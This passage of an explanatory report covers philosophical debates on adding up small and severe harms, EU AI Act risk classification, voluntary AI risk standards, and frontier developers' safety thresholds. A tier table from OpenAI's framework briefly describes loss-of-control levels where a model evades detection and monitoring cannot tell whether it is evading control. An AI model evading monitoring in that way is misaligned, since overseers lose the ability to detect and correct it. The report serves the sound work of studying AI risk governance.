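Norcross also argued that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, but few people think the government must impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. He considered eight possible differences between this and killing someone to cure headaches. He argued that not all road victims chose the risk, since many are children and others die from air pollution without going near a car. He also argued that letting people die, rather than killing them, is not enough of a difference, because most people would be just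 as shocked by a man who left a baby to drown so that he could catch a train and deliver a headache cure.

One difference that is harder to dismiss is that many road users benefit from higher speeds and may be better off taking a small extra risk than driving slowly. Norcross answered that some victims never benefit, but this doesn't address risks that are in everyone's interest.

### The middle view

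Many people would save a large group from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Frances Kamm outlined a view that fits both judgements, and Voorhoeve (2014) developed it in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. On this view, lesser claims can add up against a greater one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Mann (2026) defends a version of this view and says a claim to avoid a mild headache is too weak to be relevant against a claim to life.

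Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, decides which claims are close enough by asking whether one could sympathise with a person who put their own claim first. It is easy to sympathise with someone who would rather avoid a lifetime in bed than save a stranger's life, but hard if they would let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

The view can lead to circular choices. Suppose enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, and enough broken legs can outweigh the paralysis, but a broken leg is irrelevant to a death. A rescuer should then prevent the paralysis rather than the death, the broken legs rather than the paralysis, and the death rather than the broken legs.

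Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, avoid the circle by using a fixed threshold instead of comparing each pair of claims. This works much like the boundary of a severity tier in an engineering standard and has a similar weakness, since two almost equally serious harms can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### A million tiny risks

Safety decisions rarely involve a known victim. Suppose a headache pill gives each user a one in a million chance of dying, and a million people take it. The expected number of deaths is one, and the chance of at least one death is about 63%. Each user may have only a trivial complaint, since the pill was worth the risk for them, but across all users, relief from a million headaches is being traded against roughly one life.

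Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that two common beliefs conflict. People think it wrong to cure many headaches rather than save a life, but accept curing one person's headache at a tiny risk to their life. Anyone who keeps taking that risk will cure many headaches but probably cause a death.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, made a similar argument with numbers. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five on average. Five million people running that risk is better than all of them having a day-long headache. One death is therefore better than five million day-long headaches.

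Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Ex post contractualists look at how people end up and give priority to whoever suffers most. Ex ante contractualists discount each person's possible harm by its probability. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes an example that Johann Frick uses to defend the ex ante view, in which a virus will kill a million children unless the authorities choose one of three vaccines.

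| Vaccine | What it does | Strongest complaint after the event | Strongest complaint before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but the virus paralyses one leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Has a 0.1% chance of failing for each child | A death | A 0.1% chance of death |
| 3 | Fails for 1,000 children already identified | A death | Certain death |

The after-the-event form favours vaccine 1, because at least one child would almost certainly die with vaccine 2. Frick favours vaccine 2. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, vaccine 1 gives each child an expected value of 8 and vaccine 2 gives 9.99. Each child's guardian, caring only about that child, would therefore choose vaccine 2. The authorities could tell each family that they had done what was best for its child, though about 1,000 children would die. Scanlon originally took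 the after-the-event approach but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

Without some such change, contractualism could prohibit much of ordinary life. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday conduct, because almost everything people do puts someone at some risk.

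*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's approach cannot account for the compensation that victims of useful but risky activities should receive. If the risk was justifiable to each victim in advance, it is unclear what complaint remains after an injury.

### When someone knows the victim's name

Frick's approach also makes the right choice depend on whether anyone can identify the victim. In an example from Rüger, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thicker glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will crack and leave those hostages slightly disfigured.

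If the bystander can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism protects her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. With slight disfigurement rated 9.5 out of 10, each hostage has an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then requires the bystander to let one hostage die so that 25 avoid a minor harm. Rüger objects that this is the kind of aggregation contractualists wanted to avoid.

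Knowing who is in danger can also favour saving one person over preventing more deaths. Suppose a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on reducing 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because none of the 100 has as strong a complaint. With 1,000 miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, yet under contractualism the company should still rescue Jones. Frick concedes that this goes too far, and would count the much greater loss of life as a separate reason to choose the safety work. Rüger sees this as calling on utilitarianism whenever contractualism gives the wrong answer.

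*Risks and Weak Aggregation* proposes using each test for a different kind of case. A policymaker who only allows people to take risks that suit them should judge those risks in advance. If people's interests are known to conflict, the policymaker should consider who will end up harmed. This seems a reasonable way to distinguish the pill from the glass boxes, though a regulator may not always know which kind of case it faces.

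### Horton's case for full aggregation

Joe Horton argues that every version of the middle view fails, so people should always add harms up. *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma* (Hart, 2025) describes Horton's main argument as a dilemma. Some versions of the middle view imply that when two competing groups both gain claims, the losing group can start to win even if its new claims are fewer and weaker than the other group's.

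In a simplified example with invented scores, a death scores 100, paralysis 40 and a broken leg 4. A claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side.

| Choice | Group A | Group B | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 people facing paralysis: 400 | 200 people facing broken legs: 800 | B |
| After one person facing death joins A and two join B | 1 death and 10 cases of paralysis: 500 | 2 deaths: 200 (the broken legs no longer count) | A |

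Group B lost its priority when one more life in it was at stake. Versions that avoid this result have another problem, because they may favour A over B and C over D, but B and D together over A and C together.

*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) adds an argument based on risk and repeated decisions. The headache pill illustrates the difficulty. A doctor who gives it to one patient seems to do nothing wrong, but after a million patients has probably traded a life for a million headaches. The middle view would forbid that trade as a single choice.

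Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises even when no risk is involved. Wu argues that the middle view actually conflicts with certain principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and rejects those principles. Hart denies that the earlier dilemma is fatal. Even if Horton is right that the middle view is inconsistent, full aggregation still faces the original objection that someone may have to die so that enough other people avoid a headache.

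### Harms too small to notice

Someone might try to limit aggregation by ignoring very small harms. In 1978 Parfit described the common assumption that pain below some threshold has no moral significance, so that no amount of it could add up to an evil. He attacked this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on "mistakes in moral mathematics".

Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each used to torture one victim by pressing a button a thousand times. Each press raised the victim's pain imperceptibly, but together the presses caused agony. Now each torturer presses a button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders,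 he limited the group responsible to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

Some of the tiny steps may do harm after all. Norcross discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man wearing a device with 1,001 settings, who receives $10,000 each time he turns the current up by an amount too small to feel. He ends up in so much pain that he would return all the money to go back to zero. If no step had made any difference, the last setting would feel the same as the first. Norcross concludes that some steps must make the man worse off, whether or not he can tell which.

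Parfit thought it equally mistaken to ignore tiny chances when many people are at risk or the chance recurs often. If 400 nuclear reactors each had 100 components, and each component had a one in a million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the world would run that risk a million times in 25 days.

### Ranking by severity and adding up expected harm

These views have different implications for two simple safety rules. One is to always address the most severe hazard first, and the other is to start with the hazard that has the greatest total expected harm.

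| View | Ranking strictly by severity | Summing expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Taurek | Not required, since a rescuer may save one person's arm rather than another's life | Rejected, since harms to different people do not add up |
| Full aggregation (Norcross, Horton) | Wrong whenever the milder harm is common enough | Correct |
| After-the-event contractualism | Roughly correct if someone is almost sure to suffer the worst harm | Wrong, though numbers can break ties between equal harms |
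| Before-the-event contractualism (Frick) | Wrong if the severe harm is very unlikely for each person | Agrees when everyone faces the same risks, but can fail when a few people bear most of them |
| Middle view (Kamm, Voorhoeve) | Correct when the harms are far apart in gravity | Correct when they are close |

A strict severity ranking is therefore justified only if the harms differ greatly in severity or if lesser claims should not be added up at all. Summing expected harm requires counting every harm, including those the middle view would exclude.

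All of these arguments concern cases where helping one person means failing another. Scanlon would interrupt the World Cup broadcast because there is no other way to free Jones. If engineers could free him without interrupting it, the viewers' disappointment would be reason enough to leave the transmitter on.

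## How AI laws and general AI standards sort hazards by severity, 2021 to 2026

Legislators have to write rules for AI products that nobody has built yet, usually with little data on the harm they might cause, whereas philosophers can specify exactly who will be hurt in their examples and how badly. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024, therefore sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. Only its "high-risk" category comes with a general duty to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

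### The AI Act's categories

| Category | What puts a system in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A use on a short list, such as social scoring or recognising emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use AI for this, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| High-risk | It is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, or it has a listed use such as recruitment or credit scoring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties |
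| Transparency duties | It interacts with people or generates synthetic content | Users must know they are dealing with AI, and providers must mark synthetic content |
| Everything else | None of the above | Almost no duties under the Act |

A high-risk system can also have transparency duties. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and their own code of practice.

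The Act defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, but Koessler and colleagues point out that these do not set the boundaries between its categories. An AI system that controls a medical device and one that helps an employer decide who gets a bonus can both be high-risk. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) has the same basic duties for both, although a mistake by the first could kill a patient and one by the second would cost an employee some money.

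Severity affects a few of the bans. The ban on manipulative AI applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on using AI to recognise emotions at work has no such condition, but it has exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

Whether a system is high-risk depends more on what its provider intends it for than on how it performs. If the developer of the health assistant sold it as a tool for recommending treatments, it would probably be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and therefore high-risk. If the developer instead sold it as a writing aid and consistently excluded medical use, it would probably not be high-risk, even if it made the same mistakes about creams and heart medicine.

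Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by excluding a high-risk use in its terms of service if its advertising promotes that use. A system presented by its provider as suitable for almost anything also counts as high-risk, unless the provider clearly rules out the high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and providers classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities.

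#### The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives as an example a system that does not materially influence a decision's outcome. The Act describes four kinds of work that can qualify: performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has already done, checking past decisions for unusual patterns, and preparing material for a later assessment. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for the exemption.

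The exemption therefore depends mostly on how much influence the system has. A tool that finds duplicate job applications could qualify, while one that ranks the applicants could not, even if the job lasted only a weekend and not getting it would do little harm. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system.

#### Comparing a new use with those on the list

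The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within an area the list already covers and poses at least as great a risk as the high-risk systems already there. This test compares harms, so a new use can stay outside the high-risk rules because it is less harmful than the uses already listed. The Act doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the most harmful use on the list or the least harmful.

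This comparison determines which rules apply, not whether a particular hazard is acceptable. General product safety law still applies to products outside the category. The Commission can use the comparison to add a use to the list but not to remove one, so it can't remove recruitment software just because police software is more dangerous. To remove a use, it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

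#### Residual risk under a ban

Even the strictest category allows some residual risk. In July 2026 the EU extended its prohibited practices to AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. No provider may sell a system intended for either purpose. The ban also covers an ordinary image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

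The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, state that safeguards should match the state of the art and either prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider that meets this standard has not broken the ban if someone occasionally gets past its filters, but it must then take reasonable corrective action.

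### "Judged to be acceptable"

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to take measures against them. After that, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

In practice the provider makes this judgement, although the Act does not name who should. The provider runs the risk management process and, for most listed uses, also certifies its own compliance. Authorities can challenge the result later. The Act also sets no limit on the risk. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

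If the health assistant were high-risk, its developer would have to judge whether the risk of a rash, the risk of a wrong dose and the two combined were acceptable. The greater danger of a wrong dose would not make the rash more acceptable, because the developer would also have to judge the rash on its own. In the overall judgement, the danger of a wrong dose would leave less room for other risks, including the rash.

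The wording changed during the negotiations.

| Version | The remaining risk must be | Design must reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | "judged acceptable" | "as far as possible" |
| Parliament's amendments, 2023 | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "judged to be acceptable" | "in as far as technically feasible" |

The Commission had copied "as far as possible" from EU medical device law, but left out the clause that allows a manufacturer to stop when further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to confine the duty to the risks "most likely to occur", which could have excluded a rare catastrophe. The final Act omits that phrase but keeps another of the Council's limits, under which Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably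 reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this leaves out hazards the provider can do nothing about, although those may most need someone to judge whether they are acceptable.

#### The case for reasonableness

Before the final negotiations, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) that "as far as possible" was unworkable. Medical device makers had already struggled to tell where such a duty ends, and some consultants had advised them to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought a rule that encouraged companies to hide their reasoning was a poor way to make AI trustworthy.

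They expected companies to stop at the "state of the art" instead, which in the device industry seemed to mean little more than current good practice. For AI, that would give the largest developers a lot of influence over how much risk is acceptable. In early 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it was willing to accept, citing competition from OpenAI.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the approach of negligence law, where a court considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km per hour, for example, would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. By the same reasoning, a system whose risks are as low as engineers can make them may still be unacceptable if it offers little benefit.

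Under negligence law, the precautions required also depend on how significant a risk is, and some places, including New South Wales, require none against an insignificant risk. This comes close to accepting a hazard because it is minor, but significance depends on the likelihood of harm as well as its severity, and the risk must be insignificant in itself, not just smaller than another risk.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino discuss several serious objections to this approach. Judges struggle to weigh a complex product's safety against its social value, and there is little reason to expect engineers to do better, especially when they have to decide before anyone has used the product. Their employers also gain by settling doubts in favour of lower costs. The EU's precautionary principle, which favours caution when risks are uncertain, may also conflict with an even-handed weighing of costs and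 benefits.

They reply that "as far as possible" still requires these value judgements but leaves them to technical standards bodies. These bodies consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. They suggest using Britain's ALARP test, which favours safety, and want regulators to give more guidance and the people affected to have a say. These suggestions address the objection about legitimacy better than the one about self-interest, because the company would still make most of the estimates.

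#### What the final wording requires

The final Act adopted Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but omitted its word "reasonably" before "judged", and lawyers disagree about the effect of this wording. Suppose the health assistant's developer could stop the bad skin advice for €80,000, and preventing the rashes is worth €50,000.

- On a literal reading of "technically feasible", the developer must pay, because its engineers know how to fix the problem.
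- Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3, it must also pay, because the limit is €150,000.
- Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it may leave the fault in place.

If the fix cost €200,000, only the literal reading would require it. Any loss of usefulness should also count against the fix, for example if the assistant could avoid bad skin advice only by refusing all questions about skin.

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links "acceptable residual risk" to proportionality and ALARP. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers criticises the Act for not weighing risks against benefits, and for classifying systems without looking at individual cases or relying much on evidence. He thinks the Act therefore regulates some areas too much and others too little. The main textual argument for counting benefits is that Article 1 lists supporting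 innovation among the Act's purposes.

The missing "reasonably" may not settle the question. In its 2007 ruling on British workplace law, the European Court of Justice did not treat the earlier refusal to include "reasonably practicable" in the directive as decisive. Requiring every feasible fix at any price would also be hard to reconcile with other parts of Article 9, which call for "appropriate and targeted" measures and cover only risks that providers can reasonably reduce.

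None of these readings makes the rash acceptable merely because a wrong dose is worse. The comparison would matter only if fixing one fault made the other worse. The Act faces such a conflict between protecting privacy and preventing discrimination, because a developer may need sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find out whether its system treats groups unequally. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to other AI developers and to organisations that use AI. The EU accepts some added risk to privacy to reduce discrimination, but only where this is strictly necessary.

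### A late standard and postponed rules

The EU planned to leave much of the detail of Article 9 to a harmonised standard. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting one on AI risk management, provisionally numbered prEN 18228.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026, citing delays with both the standards and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if the standards are late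 again.

Until then, no provider has to meet the test in Article 9, and courts have no occasion to interpret it. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An old recruitment tool may therefore keep a fault that its maker would have to assess in a new one, even if nobody has judged the fault to be minor.

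The standard is unlikely to settle how much risk is acceptable, because the Commission asked for general methods that apply to many kinds of AI, not limits for particular uses. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects one good candidate in 50 and a medical device that misses one tumour in 50 could follow the same method, but someone would still have to set a limit for each.

### Voluntary frameworks

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues note that the framework recommends defining this tolerance but gives little guidance on how to do so.

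The framework is more definite about when to stop. An organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system with unacceptable risks until it can manage them. The framework gives three examples of such cases: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. The third example doesn't require the catastrophe to be imminent.

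Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the framework for developers of the largest models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. The minimum steps they expect of every developer that uses the profile include setting thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks. Developers should check these steps whenever they decide whether to continue with a major stage of development or release. They should also consider whether a model could cause severe or catastrophic harm by failing in the same way in many important settings at once, and they should track serious risks even if they can't yet measure them. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did, so that outsiders can see if they left a hazard in place for a poor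 reason.

NIST's framework comes closer than the AI Act to allowing a milder hazard to be accepted because a worse one exists. It calls for organisations to plan responses to the risks they consider "high priority", and accepting a risk can be one of those responses. It does not require similar plans for other risks. A developer with a small safety team could therefore follow the framework while fixing the dosing error and leaving the rash for later. But the framework also calls for documenting the residual risks to users, which it defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks. That sum would still include the rash, and giving the rash a lower priority would not show that it was acceptable.

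Two international standards from 2023 also leave the limit to the organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, including that the company write its own criteria for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable risks. An auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements, but the certificate doesn't show that its criteria are strict. Ziosi and colleagues add that both standards mainly address AI built for narrow purposes.

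ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so risk can include opportunities as well as losses. The ISO/IEC safety guide's definition covers only harm. This difference matters for mild hazards. If users who get a rash rarely complain or sue, the rash may barely affect the company's objectives, even though it is still unpleasant for them. A company that used ISO/IEC 23894 to prepare for the AI Act would need to add an assessment of harm to people, which Article 9 covers.

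### A hypothetical permission for mild treatments

Suppose a regulator let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician would have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

The short list would limit how severe a mistake could be. For example, the AI couldn't prescribe isotretinoin capsules, an acne medicine that can cause serious birth defects. Physicians would also have to watch how often the system made mistakes, so the regulator would not be relying on low severity alone. The permission would not depend on some other medical AI being more dangerous.

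In the EU, such a service would probably be classed as high-risk even if its treatments are mild, because software that chooses a patient's treatment is normally a medical device that needs an outside assessment. From August 2028, the service's provider would therefore have to judge the risk from each hazard, including the risk of a brief rash.

A staged review of this kind is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients had a bad reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If none of the first 500 did, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. With a skin cream, most reactions missed this way should be mild, but the same review would protect patients much less if the AI were choosing doses of heart medicine.

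## Thresholds for severe harm at frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

A regulator can make an acne service safer by limiting what it may prescribe, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't limit it to a short list of uses, because the same model may recommend skin creams, write software and explain laboratory methods. The largest developers' safety frameworks instead describe the worst harms a model could help to cause, and set points at which the company must add safeguards or stop.

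### From capability tiers to acceptance criteria

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter precautions for more capable models. The levels were named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In December OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models low, medium, high or critical in several areas. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

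Both companies were using capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger safety measures. A company can test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Finding out how many people would try to build one, or how many of them would succeed, is much harder.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the companies could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. A company could therefore keep its promise without estimating a probability. Other companies joined later, and 12 have published frameworks.

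The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for the main large-scale risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, they may not go ahead with the model until they have reduced the risk.

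The code also requires a safety margin to allow for faulty tests and safeguards that work less well than expected. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of laboratory planning tasks, but the tests may understate the model's ability by 15 percentage points. The developer should then act when the model scores 45%.

Like Article 9 of the AI Act, the code sets no limit on risk. Developers write their own acceptance criteria and must justify them. They may define the tiers by capability alone.

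### The case for stating the risk itself

Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should decide how much risk is too much before deciding which capabilities are too dangerous. They compare thresholds based on computing power, capabilities and risk. Computing power is easy to measure but a very poor guide to harm, so regulators should use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Capabilities are a better guide, and companies can test for them fairly reliably. Risk is what matters, but estimates of it are still unreliable.

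They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The company or regulator first states a limit, for example on how much a model may increase the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Analysts then map the steps from a capability to that harm and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and everyday decisions depend mainly on capability tests.

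Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a known biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.002 a year. A model that gives expert laboratory help would raise each group's chance to 1 in 2,000, and the expected number to 0.01. If the developer's limit is an increase of 0.001 a year, its safeguards must prevent at least 87.5% of the increase:

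0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008

1 − 0.001/0.008 = 0.875

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With 200 groups instead of 20, the safeguards would have to prevent 98.75% of the increase. A developer that uses a risk threshold has to state such assumptions, which stay hidden in a capability threshold.

Measuring several dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths, also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. Otherwise, it might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. If the company sets a risk limit in advance, it is less free to decide that a finished model's risk is acceptable because it wants to sell the model. Such a limit also lets engineers choose the safeguards, so a regulator doesn't lock in measures that may soon be out of date.

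Koessler and colleagues discuss four objections:

- There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them.
- A general-purpose model, like electricity, has more uses than its maker can foresee or answer for. A regulator would have to specify which effects count.
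- A company could exploit the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. Asking separate outside assessors to estimate each step of an attack would make this harder.
- Someone has to decide how to value lives and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. The reply is that companies already make these decisions, without saying so, whenever they release a model.

Koessler and colleagues limit their own proposal in response to the objection that estimates are unreliable. They think risk thresholds should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking a release.

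Developers can't simply copy a limit from another industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. A limit also has to specify which risks it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer with separate limits for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would also have to make sure that the total risk was acceptable.

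### OpenAI's tiers and its test for residual risk

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified the required safeguards.

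The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings because they had played no practical part in the work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It has three tiers.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model helps no more than public resources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack | It offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help | It reliably completes multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts |
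| 2 | It removes obstacles that stop small organisations from attacking on a larger scale | It enables people with basic training to create known threats | It roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection |
| 3 | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably tell whether it is evading control |

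OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except for the part on AI self-improvement. It has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, and thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing beforehand.

Even Tier 1 includes harmful attacks, such as OpenAI's example of a coordinated campaign affecting several organisations. The tier describes how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities, and an attack that needs little help from AI can still do a lot of damage.

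To decide whether to release a model that has reached a tier, OpenAI assesses the residual risk, taking account of the scale and probability of harm, and adds a safety margin. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasons and any foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

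This procedure has most of the parts of an acceptance test, but the framework gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk, and its tiers don't seem to be based on one. Under the 2026 framework, a risk is systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the 2025 definition of severe harm, yet Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The tiers may still be sensible, because a model that helps novices make such weapons might cause harm on either scale. But if OpenAI had calculated the tiers from a limit on harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, such a large change in the definition would probably have changed them.

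OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough. It also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and then to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments that developers commonly use: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

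British inspectors can compare a hazardous site's safety case with the Health and Safety Executive's limits and the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A developer that writes a safety case for an AI model still needs a standard of acceptable risk that the case must show the model meets.

### Attempts to supply the numbers

Three research teams have tried to estimate the probabilities that the frameworks leave out.

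#### Bands of likelihood and severity

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow a method that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. Assessors work through a list covering a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and access to tools, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios showing step by step how it could lead to harm. They consider both harm from a model's mistakes and harm it could cause by doing something well, such as planning a cyberattack.

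Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, which range from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A matrix then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Assessors estimate a scenario's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has a dangerous capability, a 1 in 100 chance that someone misuses it if the capability exists, and a 1 in 10 chance that the misuse causes harm. The scenario's probability is then 1 in 10,000. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true probability could be from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10.

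Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence supports. They concede that the results depend on the assessors' judgement, may not be perfectly reproducible, and are very hard to check for events that have never happened. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method keeps the highest estimate so that it doesn't understate the risk. Their workbook for assessors was still in initial user testing, so the method does not yet have a record of accurate estimates.

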